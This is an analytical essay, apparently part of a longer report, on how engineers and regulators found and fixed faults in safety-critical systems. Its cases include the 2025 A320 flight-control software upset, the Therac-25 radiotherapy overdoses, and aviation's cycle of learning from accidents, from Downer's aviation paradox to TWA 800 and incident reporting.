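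Dewi Daniels (2025) offered a more specific version of the second possibility. When he worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, the software had to keep three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the computer could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two. He guessed that the developers of L104 had added a function without protecting the new data it needed. Michael Pont (2025) wondered whether the larger program had left less memory for duplicate copies, but called this pure speculation.

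Airbus's description of the fix is consistent with Daniels's guess. The company told the BBC that the fix works by "rapid refreshing of the corrupted parameter", so that the wrong value has no time to affect the controls. This implies that particles can still flip bits in a repaired computer. However, none of these engineers had inspected the code, and Airbus has not publicly explained why L104 lacked this protection.

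According to the BEA's notice, the upset probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers who sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales in 2026 cite this as evidence against the solar explanation. They also allege that JetBlue knew of problems with the computers. A switchover is compatible with a bit flip, because corrupted data in one computer could cause the other to take over. But the published evidence does not rule out that the switchover disturbed the elevators by itself.

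The NTSB's preliminary report, released on January 29, 2026, described Airbus's concern that the software's design was a possible contributing factor. It did not mention radiation. The investigation was still open in May, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter, SCSC (2026). EASA's July 2026 directive still refers to a "possible contributing factor", but the notice announcing it is firmer, describing "a susceptibility introduced by a software update" that appeared on JetBlue 1230.

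### An earlier upset: Qantas 72

In *Airbus A320 recall and solar radiation* (2025), space researchers at the University of Surrey called the JetBlue event "uncannily similar" to one on October 7, 2008. That day, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people.

Australian investigators published their conclusions in December 2011. One of the three units that supply air data had repeatedly sent false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings. The flight-control computers were supposed to filter out such spikes, but in one very specific pattern, spikes from a single unit could get through and cause the computers to command the elevators to push the nose down.

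If Airbus's account of the JetBlue upset is right, software turned a wrong value into an elevator command on both that flight and Qantas 72. But on Qantas 72 the bad data came from outside the flight-control computer, and the weakness was in the basic algorithm, so Airbus had no recent update to undo and had to change the algorithm.

Airbus knew from Qantas 72 what bad data could do to the elevators, and Daniels notes that American and European regulators had long required aircraft systems to withstand single event upsets. So L104 probably did not expose a gap in the requirements, and the failure more likely lay in checking that the new version still met them. An update can undo protection gained from an earlier lesson, so engineers have to test again for the old requirements as well as the new functions. Ladkin thought his colleagues were most astonished that the developers had got the system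 right and then got it wrong while developing it further.

### The directive of July 2026

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order on July 22. It kept the central requirement, so airlines still may not put L104 back on the affected aircraft. The main changes were these:

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited computer | ELAC B with L104 | The same, identified by two part numbers |
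| Acceptable replacement | L103+ only | L103+, or any later version that Airbus has approved for the aircraft and that is not L104 |
| Flight manual | No instruction | Airlines must amend it within seven days on the affected aircraft |

The second change in the new directive matters most for the future because it lets Airbus bring back the withdrawn functions in a later version without another change to the order. Under the emergency order, an airline needed special approval to install any version other than L103+, even a corrected successor to L104.

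Airbus had not given up on those functions. Its February 2026 brochure, *Safety Beyond Standard*, still offers the limit on raising the nose and puts that function's share of the A320 fleet at 20 percent. Its catalog from the same month, *A320 family Digest of available enhancements*, no longer has an entry for L104.

### Why the fix took only 29 days

The JetBlue aircraft landed, so investigators had its recorders, computers and crew. Its recorded data pointed to a particular computer, whereas investigators of the USAir crash had spent years trying to infer the rudder's position. Engineers could then look for a fault in that computer and compare its software with the previous version.

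Airbus also had a replacement ready in L103+, an earlier version that airlines already knew. Boeing had none for the MAX, so the FAA's order after the Lion Air crash relied on pilots. Airbus had determined that the versions before the faulty one did not have the vulnerability. Going back meant losing the new protections, but this was probably a small loss. According to Airbus's brochure, its aircraft have about one significant loss-of-control upset every two years, and none had a fatal accident of that kind in ten years. An elevator fault that might break up an aircraft in cruise was a much greater danger.

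The aircraft still faced some risk during the 29 days between the upset and the order. If each of the 6,000 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, together they would have flown about 1.4 million hours in that time. Airbus could not have shortened that period much without knowing which system had failed.

Finally, regulators could compel every airline to act, and they did so before anyone had proved the cause. In its alert, Airbus could only ask airlines to act, and some might have waited until after the busy Thanksgiving weekend. EASA's directive bound operators in Europe, and the FAA's order bound American operators the same day.

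## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine: six overdoses before an adequate fix

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from the effects. Its manufacturer settled on a final correction plan in July 1987, more than two years after the first overdose. By comparison, Airbus and its regulators took 29 days to get from one upset to a fix for every affected A320. Only eleven Therac-25s existed, five in the United States and six in Canada, so the manufacturer could have warned every owner with a few phone calls.

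According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could learn little about how the manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed its software.

### Two beams and one turntable

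The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to destroy tumors. For shallow tumors, it used the electrons directly, and magnets swept the narrow beam across the treatment area. For deeper tumors, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger.

A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and a light that showed the operator where the beam would land. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on with the turntable in the wrong position, so that nothing weakened or spread it.

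The earlier Therac-20 prevented this with interlocks, which were circuits and mechanical devices independent of the computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer, left out many of the interlocks and relied on software instead. One programmer wrote that software over several years, reusing parts of the programs for older Therac machines.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis, a fault tree, assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, did not require its full approval process for the Therac-25, so AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market.

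### Six overdoses

On June 3, 1985, a woman at the Kennestone cancer center in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during electron treatment near her collarbone. She told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. About two weeks later the center's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as though the burn had gone through her body. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. Still asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and engineers told him three days later that it could not. AECL changed nothing, and it did not investigate when the patient sued that November.

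On July 26 a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a woman's treatment for cervical cancer, and the console displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, the key to proceed, each time the machine stopped, until it had run five times. Operators normally did this because the machines often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic counted about 40 low-dose-rate warnings on some days. An AECL technician later estimated that the Hamilton patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement had she lived.

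AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected one of the three small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and changed how the computer read them. In the meantime, it advised American users to check the turntable's position by eye, without mentioning that a patient had been hurt. It told hospitals that the change made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but admitted to the FDA that it was not sure of the cause. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic and Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau both wanted a separate device to verify the turntable's position. The bureau also wanted faults in the dose rate to end the treatment. AECL did not add the device, and only reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

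The third patient, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after a treatment in December 1985. The machine already had the changes AECL made after the Hamilton accident. Staff suspected her heating pad, but an X-ray showed that its wires did not match the stripes. AECL answered the hospital's letter with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been "no other instances of similar damage". The hospital accepted this, partly because of the claimed 100,000-fold improvement, and recorded the cause as unknown. AECL made no changes in response to the injury, which left the patient with a minor disability.

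More is known about the two accidents at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler because the center's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated them. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the prescribed one. She pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator did not know he was in trouble until he pounded on the door, because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. He died five months later.

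AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. They told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient and, according to Hager, that AECL knew of no such accidents. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital returned the machine to service on April 7.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the beam struck another man on the side of the face. He died within three weeks. Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type quickly. On April 15, AECL told users to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open.

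The last overdose happened in Yakima on January 17, 1987. The operator put the turntable in the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then commanded it to return to the treatment position. The beam came on with the mirror still in place. The console showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed P. The patient had been prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April. AECL found another software fault and phoned users with instructions for avoiding it. An AECL manager acknowledged that the changes planned since the Tyler accidents, which had not yet been installed, would have prevented this one.

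### The missed correction and the counter

The program ran several tasks at once. After the operator entered a prescription, one task set the strength of the beam and then took about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend it. This task looked for corrections only while setting the first magnet. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the task could miss the change and leave the beam at X-ray strength. Another task registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and no part of the program compared the beam's strength with the turntable's position.

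Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of several events finishes first. It explains why the fault appeared when an experienced operator ran the machine but not when a visiting engineer did.

The Therac-20 had the same fault that killed two people in Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever new students used it, and he found that certain ways of editing the prescription caused this. The fault did no more than blow fuses there because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

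The fault behind the last Yakima overdose involved a counter. While the machine waited for the operator, the program repeatedly ran a setup routine, adding one to the counter each time. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter was stored in a single byte, which can hold only the values 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the mirror in its path.

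If the button was pressed at a random moment, the chance of hitting the wrong pass was about 1 in 256. An engineer who repeated the procedure 50 times would still have had an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The simple fix was to have the program store a fixed number instead of counting.

Nobody knows which faults caused the first three overdoses. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the one in Hamilton, since the machine's behavior and the injury resembled those of the last accident in Yakima.

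### Why the early fixes failed

After Hamilton, AECL modified the machines to remove a cause it had only guessed at, as engineers had done with the Comet. But AECL also put a number on its guess, and because of that number the hospital in Yakima stopped suspecting the machine.

Taping over the key after the Tyler accidents was a reasonable interim measure against a known fault, but it did nothing about other faults. The FDA also objected that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor the hazard and seemed to present the inconvenience of losing the key as the greater problem.

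Each hospital saw only one or two strange injuries, so AECL was in the best position to see a pattern, but it told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that there was none. When users complained in 1986 that they had heard too little, its representative said the company did not want to spread rumors. AECL also investigated its own machine. At a meeting in March 1987, its quality assurance manager claimed that two outside experts had reviewed the software but could not name them, and refused to let users see the source code.

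AECL may not have been covering up the overdoses. FDA investigators found that it had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents. Its engineers may also have believed their own analysis that an overdose was impossible, which would have given them little reason to look for one.

### The corrective plan

On May 2, 1986, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective, which required AECL to propose a corrective action plan for the agency to approve. AECL submitted six versions of the plan.

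| Date | What AECL proposed | How the FDA responded |
|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | Fix the Tyler fault and shut the beam off after one abnormally strong pulse | Asked for details of the software and a test plan |
| November 1986 | Twelve more software changes and a test plan | Refused to let operators press P after dose faults; wanted clearer warnings and rigorous tests after every change |
| December 1986 | End treatment after dose faults and explain error messages | After the Yakima overdose, demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable |
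| March 1987 | Fix the Yakima fault and add turntable protection | Found errors in the description of the circuit |
| May 1987 | Further changes after a meeting with users | Approved it, subject to test results and an independent safety analysis |
| July 1987 | Changes based on the tests and the safety analysis | Had already given verbal approval |

The agency had to ask for basic evidence. In September 1986 AECL admitted that no single test plan for the software existed. In June 1987 AECL's test data seemed to show that the Tyler fix did not work. The company explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

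The FDA's attitude changed after the last overdose. An official wrote in February 1987 that he was "not convinced that there are not other software glitches" that could cause serious injury. That month the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, and the advice remained in effect until August. Hospitals could still use the machine if a patient's need outweighed the risk. Leveson and Turner note that there is no simple way to decide when to withdraw a device that also saves lives. Some cancer patients may not have had another machine nearby, whereas an airline can usually move its passengers to another aircraft.

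The most important changes in the final plan did not depend on finding every software fault:

- A hardware circuit stopped the beam after a single pulse above a safe level.
- A separate sensor on the turntable showed operators its exact position.
- An interlock prevented the beam from coming on if the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions.
- Another interlock ensured that the target and filter were in place for X-rays.

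Users had pressed for several of these, and some had already added their own protection, such as an interlock at the Vancouver clinic that AECL called redundant. The new safety analysis then led to ten more hardware changes, which AECL expected to finish by mid-1989. They included backups for the software that spread the electron beam.

### What hospitals had to report

According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*, manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the agency since December 1984, six months before the first overdose. Hospitals had no such duty, so reporting depended on a manufacturer recognizing that its device might be at fault. AECL did not file an accident report on the Tyler overdoses until April 15, 1986, and the FDA first heard of them from the Texas health department.

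In 1986 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. The more serious the problem, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. From November 1991, a 1990 law required hospitals to report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

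Reports from manufacturers almost quadrupled, but GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) concluded that the FDA still did not have an early warning system. The agency delayed processing nearly 50,000 malfunction reports for almost two years to handle reports of deaths and injuries first. Hospitals also did not report about 5,000 deaths that manufacturers reported, though the law may not have required them to report every one. Underreporting is still very likely, according to *Food and Drug Administration Database Secondary Analysis*, which covers reports on one type of surgical device from 2014 to 2024.

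### Does repair after accidents only treat symptoms?

Leveson and Turner drew a general lesson from the Therac-25: "There is always another software bug." Accidents rarely repeat themselves exactly, so a manufacturer that fixes only the cause of the last accident can still have a different one. In their view, the deeper causes were AECL's overconfidence in its software, the missing interlocks, the lack of a procedure for following up reports, and unrealistic estimates of risk. Any of these could have led to another accident after AECL had corrected both known faults.

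In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argued that little had improved in 30 years. Similar radiation overdoses had continued, and investigators still did superficial work, blaming operators and patching symptoms. She also believes that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, not from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. If so, checking that a program meets its requirements will not find the problem. MCAS supports her view because it worked as its designers had specified.

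But her own best example of a successful safety program began with an accident. The US Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, after losing the *Thresher* in 1963. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years, but over the next 54 years it lost none that the program had certified. SUBSAFE changed what counted as evidence of safety for a whole class of vessels, so learning from an accident can go well beyond its immediate cause.

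The other reply to Leveson is that even narrow fixes add up if the design stays the same. Downer notes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that manufacturers kept airliner designs stable by delaying or giving up attractive innovations. Each repair therefore left fewer faults in a design that engineers would keep using. Downer does not expect this to work for nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up enough experience.

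The Therac-25 had the same disadvantage, because its design was new and there were only eleven machines. AECL had kept some of the old software but removed the hardware that made its faults harmless, so years of safe use of the Therac-20 were little evidence that the new machine was safe. Downer's argument therefore does not justify AECL's early fixes. The later interlocks answer Leveson's objection better, because they limit the harm from faults that nobody has found. Edward Miller, the FDA official who handled the case, could not promise that the agency had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe.

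## What made the revision cycle work in aviation

In the five engineering cases, investigators took between a week and eight years to find a cause, and some corrections took two decades to reach every machine. Metal fatigue has two rows in this comparison because the Comet crashes and the Aloha accident led to different changes.

| Case | How the failure appeared | Time to find the cause | What changed | How fast the change spread | Deaths before the fix |
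|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Two aircraft broke up in flight | About a year | Fatigue tests on a complete, unused cabin | Fleet withdrawn within days of the second crash; new test from 1956 | 56 |
| Aloha 243 | Cabin skin tore away in flight | About a year | Inspections, corrosion control, new joints, limits on service life | In stages, 1988 to 2010 | 1 |
| 737 rudder | Two crashes and an upset | Eight years | Valve, crew procedures, recorders, then the whole rudder control system | New valve due by 1999, new system by 2008 | 157 |
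| 737 MAX | Two crashes | About a week | Crew procedure, then software and training | Procedure in nine days, software after two years | 346 |
| A320 | One upset | Under a month, still not proved | Return to older software | Ordered after 29 days, due before the next flight | 0 |
| Therac-25 | Six overdoses | Ten months for the first fault; three overdoses never explained | Hardware interlocks | Plan settled after two years, work due to end in 1989 | 3 |

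Of the 563 people who died in these cases, 313 died after a first accident in the same series.

Such repeated accidents are hard to reconcile with aviation's overall safety record, which is far better than that of most complex machines. John Downer's explanation of that record is the most developed, and it starts from a problem with testing.

### One failure in a billion hours

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of one failure per billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures. The chance that it survives a test of T hours is e^(−T/1 billion). To be 95 percent confident that a system is no worse than this, engineers need a test that a system failing at this rate would pass only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−T/1 billion) equal to 0.05 gives T = 1 billion × ln 20, or about 3 billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system would have to run for about 342,000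 years, or a thousand copies for 342 years each. If one copy failed during the test, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Western-built jets have not flown that many hours in their entire history. They flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 and 1.97 billion since 1959, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026).

Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole system. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, two independent copies have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which the copies were not independent. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a warning of it as an instrument fault.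 The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash. In 1989, fragments of an exploding engine cut all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10. If even one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables both parts, the chance of losing both is about one in a million, a hundred times higher than if they were independent.

Tests of single parts are also open to dispute. To find out whether an engine can withstand bird strikes, engineers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Specialists still argue about the right species, number and speed.

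Downer argues that, by this reasoning, experts should be unable to predict that a new airliner will be extremely safe. Yet the aircraft they approve usually turn out to be about as safe as they predicted. He calls this the aviation paradox.

### Learning one design slowly

Downer argues that regulators really judge a new aircraft by how earlier aircraft performed, not by tests and calculations, whatever their documents imply. They satisfy themselves that the changes made since will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as safe. This works because of three conditions that depend on each other.

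Service experience reveals rare faults that no test would. Engineers correct these faults through recursive practice, the habit of studying each failure and refining the design. Stable designs keep the corrections useful, because most are very specific. A lesson about cracks around one kind of rivet in salty air helps little if the next aircraft has no such rivets. Manufacturers therefore put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

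Predicting safety requires less learning than improving it. A regulator can predict a new aircraft's accident rate from that of a similar older one, even if nobody has learned anything since the older one was built.

Downer somewhat overstates what service experience can show. Flying cannot confirm that a particular failure is as rare as one in a billion hours either, because that would take 3 billion hours and no fleet has flown that many. But it can confirm the rate of catastrophes from all system failures together. The original British limit for that rate was one in 10 million hours, and 30 million hours without a catastrophe are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that a design meets it. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft flies that much in two years. Passengers care about the total rate, so being unable to confirm individual rates matters less to them than to an engineer who has to justify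 the rate for a single valve.

Design stability is also hard to enforce. Regulators can demand more scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications, but Downer points out that no rule can fully define a light modification. Boeing, for example, presented MCAS as an addition to existing software. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the judgment of managers who have a financial reason to call a change small, and Downer doubts that Boeing's culture still supports good judgment. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Downer found this worrying because the error was so ordinary, rather than a subtle one that had escaped every test.

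### Concorde and nuclear reactors

If Downer is right, an airliner that abandons the usual design should be less safe, even if the same regulators approve it by the same methods. Concorde is a test case. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing shape, unusual landing gear and heat-resistant alloys. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before one crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. That is 20 fatal accidents per million flights, roughly 200 times the present rate for jets.

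But a rate based on one crash is very uncertain. According to Boeing, the DC-10 and the earliest 737s, which flew in the same period, had around one fatal crash per million flights. An aircraft with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights. Concorde was probably more dangerous than its contemporaries, but its record alone is too short to establish by how much.

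The details of the accident are better evidence for Downer's argument. Metal debris on the runway burst a tire, and pieces of the tire hit the wing and caused a fuel leak that caught fire. Concorde's tires had burst dozens of times before. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that in 1995 British Airways recommended changing a water deflector near the wheels, and that investigators found Air France had not done so. With so few aircraft and only two airlines flying them, warnings accumulated slowly, and nobody made sure that every Concorde was modified in response.

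Nuclear reactors are a harder case because nobody can build thousands of them. There were about 400 in 2011. Even if all of them had run since the 1950s without an accident, they would have accumulated only about 210 million hours, less than a tenth of what the 95 percent calculation requires. They also differ in type, generation and adaptations to each site. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, which for 400 reactors means one every seven or eight years.

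After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that those reactors differed from plants elsewhere. Downer replies that, if so, years of safe operation at one plant are equally weak evidence about the next. Reactors may differ less than he suggests, at least in the United States. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the authorities there historically mandated one basic design. But the United States has only about a hundred reactors, so even identical ones would gather operating experience slowly.

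### The institutions around the aircraft

Thousands of similar aircraft produce lessons only if people record them and act on them. In the five cases, this depended on six conditions:

- Investigators were separate from the regulator and the manufacturer. The NTSB could blame the 737's rudder without the agreement of Boeing or the FAA, whereas AECL investigated its own radiotherapy machine.
- People could report mistakes without punishment. Besides NASA's reporting system, many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, which responds to reports with corrective action instead of discipline, as FAA's *AC 120-66C* explains. NBAA (2019), a business aviation association, lists the exceptions, including crime, intentional disregard for safety and falsified reports.
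- The evidence survived. Recorders and an intact computer made the A320 investigation quick, while missing measurements of the rudder cost the NTSB years.
- Findings reached competitors. By 1998 more than 100 airlines took part in a British Airways system for pooling safety data, according to the National Research Council. The hospitals with Therac-25s had nothing similar until users began comparing notes.
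- Somebody could order a change to every machine, including those that had never failed.
- Owners lost money when anyone crashed. Airlines that had never had an accident with the MAX could not fly it for 20 months. Manufacturers also know that a reputation for unreliability can be a commercial disaster, which in Downer's view is why they accept the cost of delaying attractive innovations.

These conditions make a good correction possible but do not guarantee one. Nearly all of them held after the Lion Air crash, yet the interim order failed.

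### TWA 800 and the cost of a fix

Owners may also resist a fix that costs more than they expect to lose. On July 17, 1996, a TWA Boeing 747 exploded soon after takeoff from New York, killing all 230 people on board. After four years the NTSB concluded that fuel vapor had ignited in a nearly empty tank between the wings. The most likely cause was a short circuit that sent too much voltage into the fuel gauge wiring, but investigators could not be certain. Heat from air-conditioning equipment under the tank had made the vapor easier to ignite.

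Engineers could prevent another explosion by removing either the sparks or the flammable vapor. Some military aircraft already had nitrogen in their tanks to keep the vapor from igniting, and in December 1996 the NTSB urged the FAA to consider this for airliners. Industry advisory groups told the agency in 1998 and 2001 that adding nitrogen would cost too much for the benefit. The calculations supported them, because such explosions were rare and the estimated number of future lives saved was small.

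The FAA's 2001 rule therefore concentrated on sparks, requiring manufacturers to re-examine their fuel tanks for anything that could ignite the vapor and correct what they found. This approach protects an aircraft only if engineers find every possible source, whereas nitrogen also protects it from sources nobody has thought of. That same year, the tank of a Thai Airways 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok, killing a crew member.

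FAA researchers then developed a lighter and simpler nitrogen system, which made a requirement easier to justify. In July 2008, twelve years after the crash, the agency required most large passenger jets with high-risk tanks to have such a system or equivalent protection, and gave airlines until 2017 to finish modifying existing aircraft.

### How much safer flying has become

Jet airliners are far safer than they used to be. According to Boeing, the older types that have left service, such as the Comet and the 707, had about three fatal crashes per million flights. The generation of 737s before the MAX has had fewer than 0.1. The MAX's rate is 0.27 because its two fatal crashes came so early in its service, though it has had none since 2019.

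The figures for 2025 depend on what is counted. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives three fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights, or 0.09 per million, down from 0.12 in 2024. This count excludes Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed after takeoff in June and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. Including it would raise the rate to 0.11. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts both turboprops and the Air India crash. It recorded eight fatal accidents in 2025, and an average of one per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025.

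One crash changes the annual rate of fatal accidents so much that the trend is clear only over longer periods. Boeing calculates that the rate fell by 60 percent between the decade ending in 2015 and the decade ending in 2025.

Aviation safety did not improve steadily. In 1998 the National Research Council committee found that the accident rate had improved only slightly in 20 years, while air travel had grown about 5 percent a year. Investigations, directives and new rules continued throughout that period, so the revision cycle alone cannot explain why the rate fell quickly in the 1960s, slowly in the 1980s and quickly again after 2000.

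The committee called the existing process highly effective, because aircraft system malfunctions caused only a small share of accidents. Most had other causes, such as a crew flying a working aircraft into a mountain. If the process had already removed most of the mechanical causes, further corrections to the machinery could do little to reduce the total number of accidents.

### Better aircraft or better lessons?

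Airbus credits much of the progress to technology. Its newest generation of aircraft, with electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits, has had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over ten years, compared with 0.14 for the previous generation. Airbus benefits from this comparison, since all the airliners it now sells belong to the newest generation. Older aircraft also tend to fly for different airlines, sometimes in countries with weaker oversight, so design may not explain the whole gap.

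Engines are the best example of progress that did not depend on crashes. Manufacturers would have improved them anyway, because airlines wanted engines that burned less fuel and needed fewer repairs.

Aviation's warning systems and crew training also came partly from the revision cycle. An engineer had already invented a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, but the FAA required it on all large airliners only after a TWA 727 hit a mountain while approaching Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. A collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986 similarly led Congress to require equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Airlines began training crews to question their captains after several accidents in which a junior pilot had noticed the danger and said too little.

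So the two explanations overlap. Inventors supplied better equipment, but it often became mandatory only after an accident. Nobody can measure how much each contributed by rerunning history without the investigations, so some researchers have compared airlines with one another instead.

### Do airlines learn from accidents?

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They tested whether an airline's record over three years, with recent events counting more, predicted its accident and incident rate the next year. They controlled for factors including the airline's size, age and profits.

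In one study, airlines with more past accidents and incidents later had lower rates of both, but the variety of causes mattered more than the number of events. The study sorted causes into 23 categories and gave each airline a score that was zero if all its events had the same cause and rose as the causes became more numerous and more evenly spread. A typical increase in this score was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. When the analysis included the score, the number of past events no longer had a clear effect.

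An airline executive gave an example of why variety among accidents might help. Within one year, a pilot crashed after taking off without removing ice from the aircraft, and in a separate accident mechanics forgot to replace covers on both engines, which then lost their oil. Either accident alone would have looked like one person's mistake. Because they were so different, the airline looked for a shared cause and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics.

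The benefit was mainly limited to airlines with few types of aircraft. It applied to mistakes by pilots, cabin crew, ground staff and mechanics, but not to faulty equipment. This fits the division of labor in the revision cycle, since an airline can change its own training and schedules but depends on the manufacturer and the regulator to correct a rudder valve. The study is good evidence that airlines learn, but provides little evidence on whether requirements for aircraft design improve in the same way. Part of the effect of past events may also have another cause, since bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nobody learns anything.

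In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied whether US airlines learned from both accidents and near misses between 1990 and 2007. They found that airlines improved after their own accidents and after those of other airlines, but improved after near misses only when the danger had been obvious. Madsen told The Daily Universe, his university's newspaper, that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that the ones that seem harmless "might be slipping through the cracks".

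The flight before Lion Air 610, whose crew coped with the same fault, was such a near miss.

### Looking for trouble before the accident

As accidents become rarer, there is less to learn from them, which Flight Safety Foundation (2022) gives as one reason to study ordinary flights too. The National Research Council committee had already urged the FAA to act on incident data before anyone died. It recommended wider use of recorders that could store up to 400 kinds of measurement and that airlines could read after each flight. In 1991, when the FAA sponsored a study of how foreign airlines used such data, no US airline had a program for using it.

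The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the US government and the industry founded in 1997, applied this idea nationally. Its members picked the kinds of accident that killed the most people, such as flying a working plane into the ground by mistake or losing control in the air. They worked out which changes in equipment, training or procedures would save the most lives, and airlines adopted them voluntarily. CAST aimed to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80 percent in ten years, and the FAA credits it with helping to cut that risk by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

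That figure is encouraging, but it does not separate the effect of CAST's work from that of newer aircraft introduced in the same years, and a few large crashes at either end of the period would change it considerably. The later record is stronger support, since no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025.

Voluntary programs also miss some incidents. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 reports by commercial pilots in Europe, found that how often pilots reported an incident depended on the kind of error behind it. Opportunities to learn were especially scarce when a pilot had made a bad decision, though confidential reporting helped. Pierobon (2026) points out in *Trusting the Process* that pilots and mechanics also need to believe that somebody will act on their reports.

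Even excellent data can go unused. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB later found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the records but had not moved the helicopter route in response.

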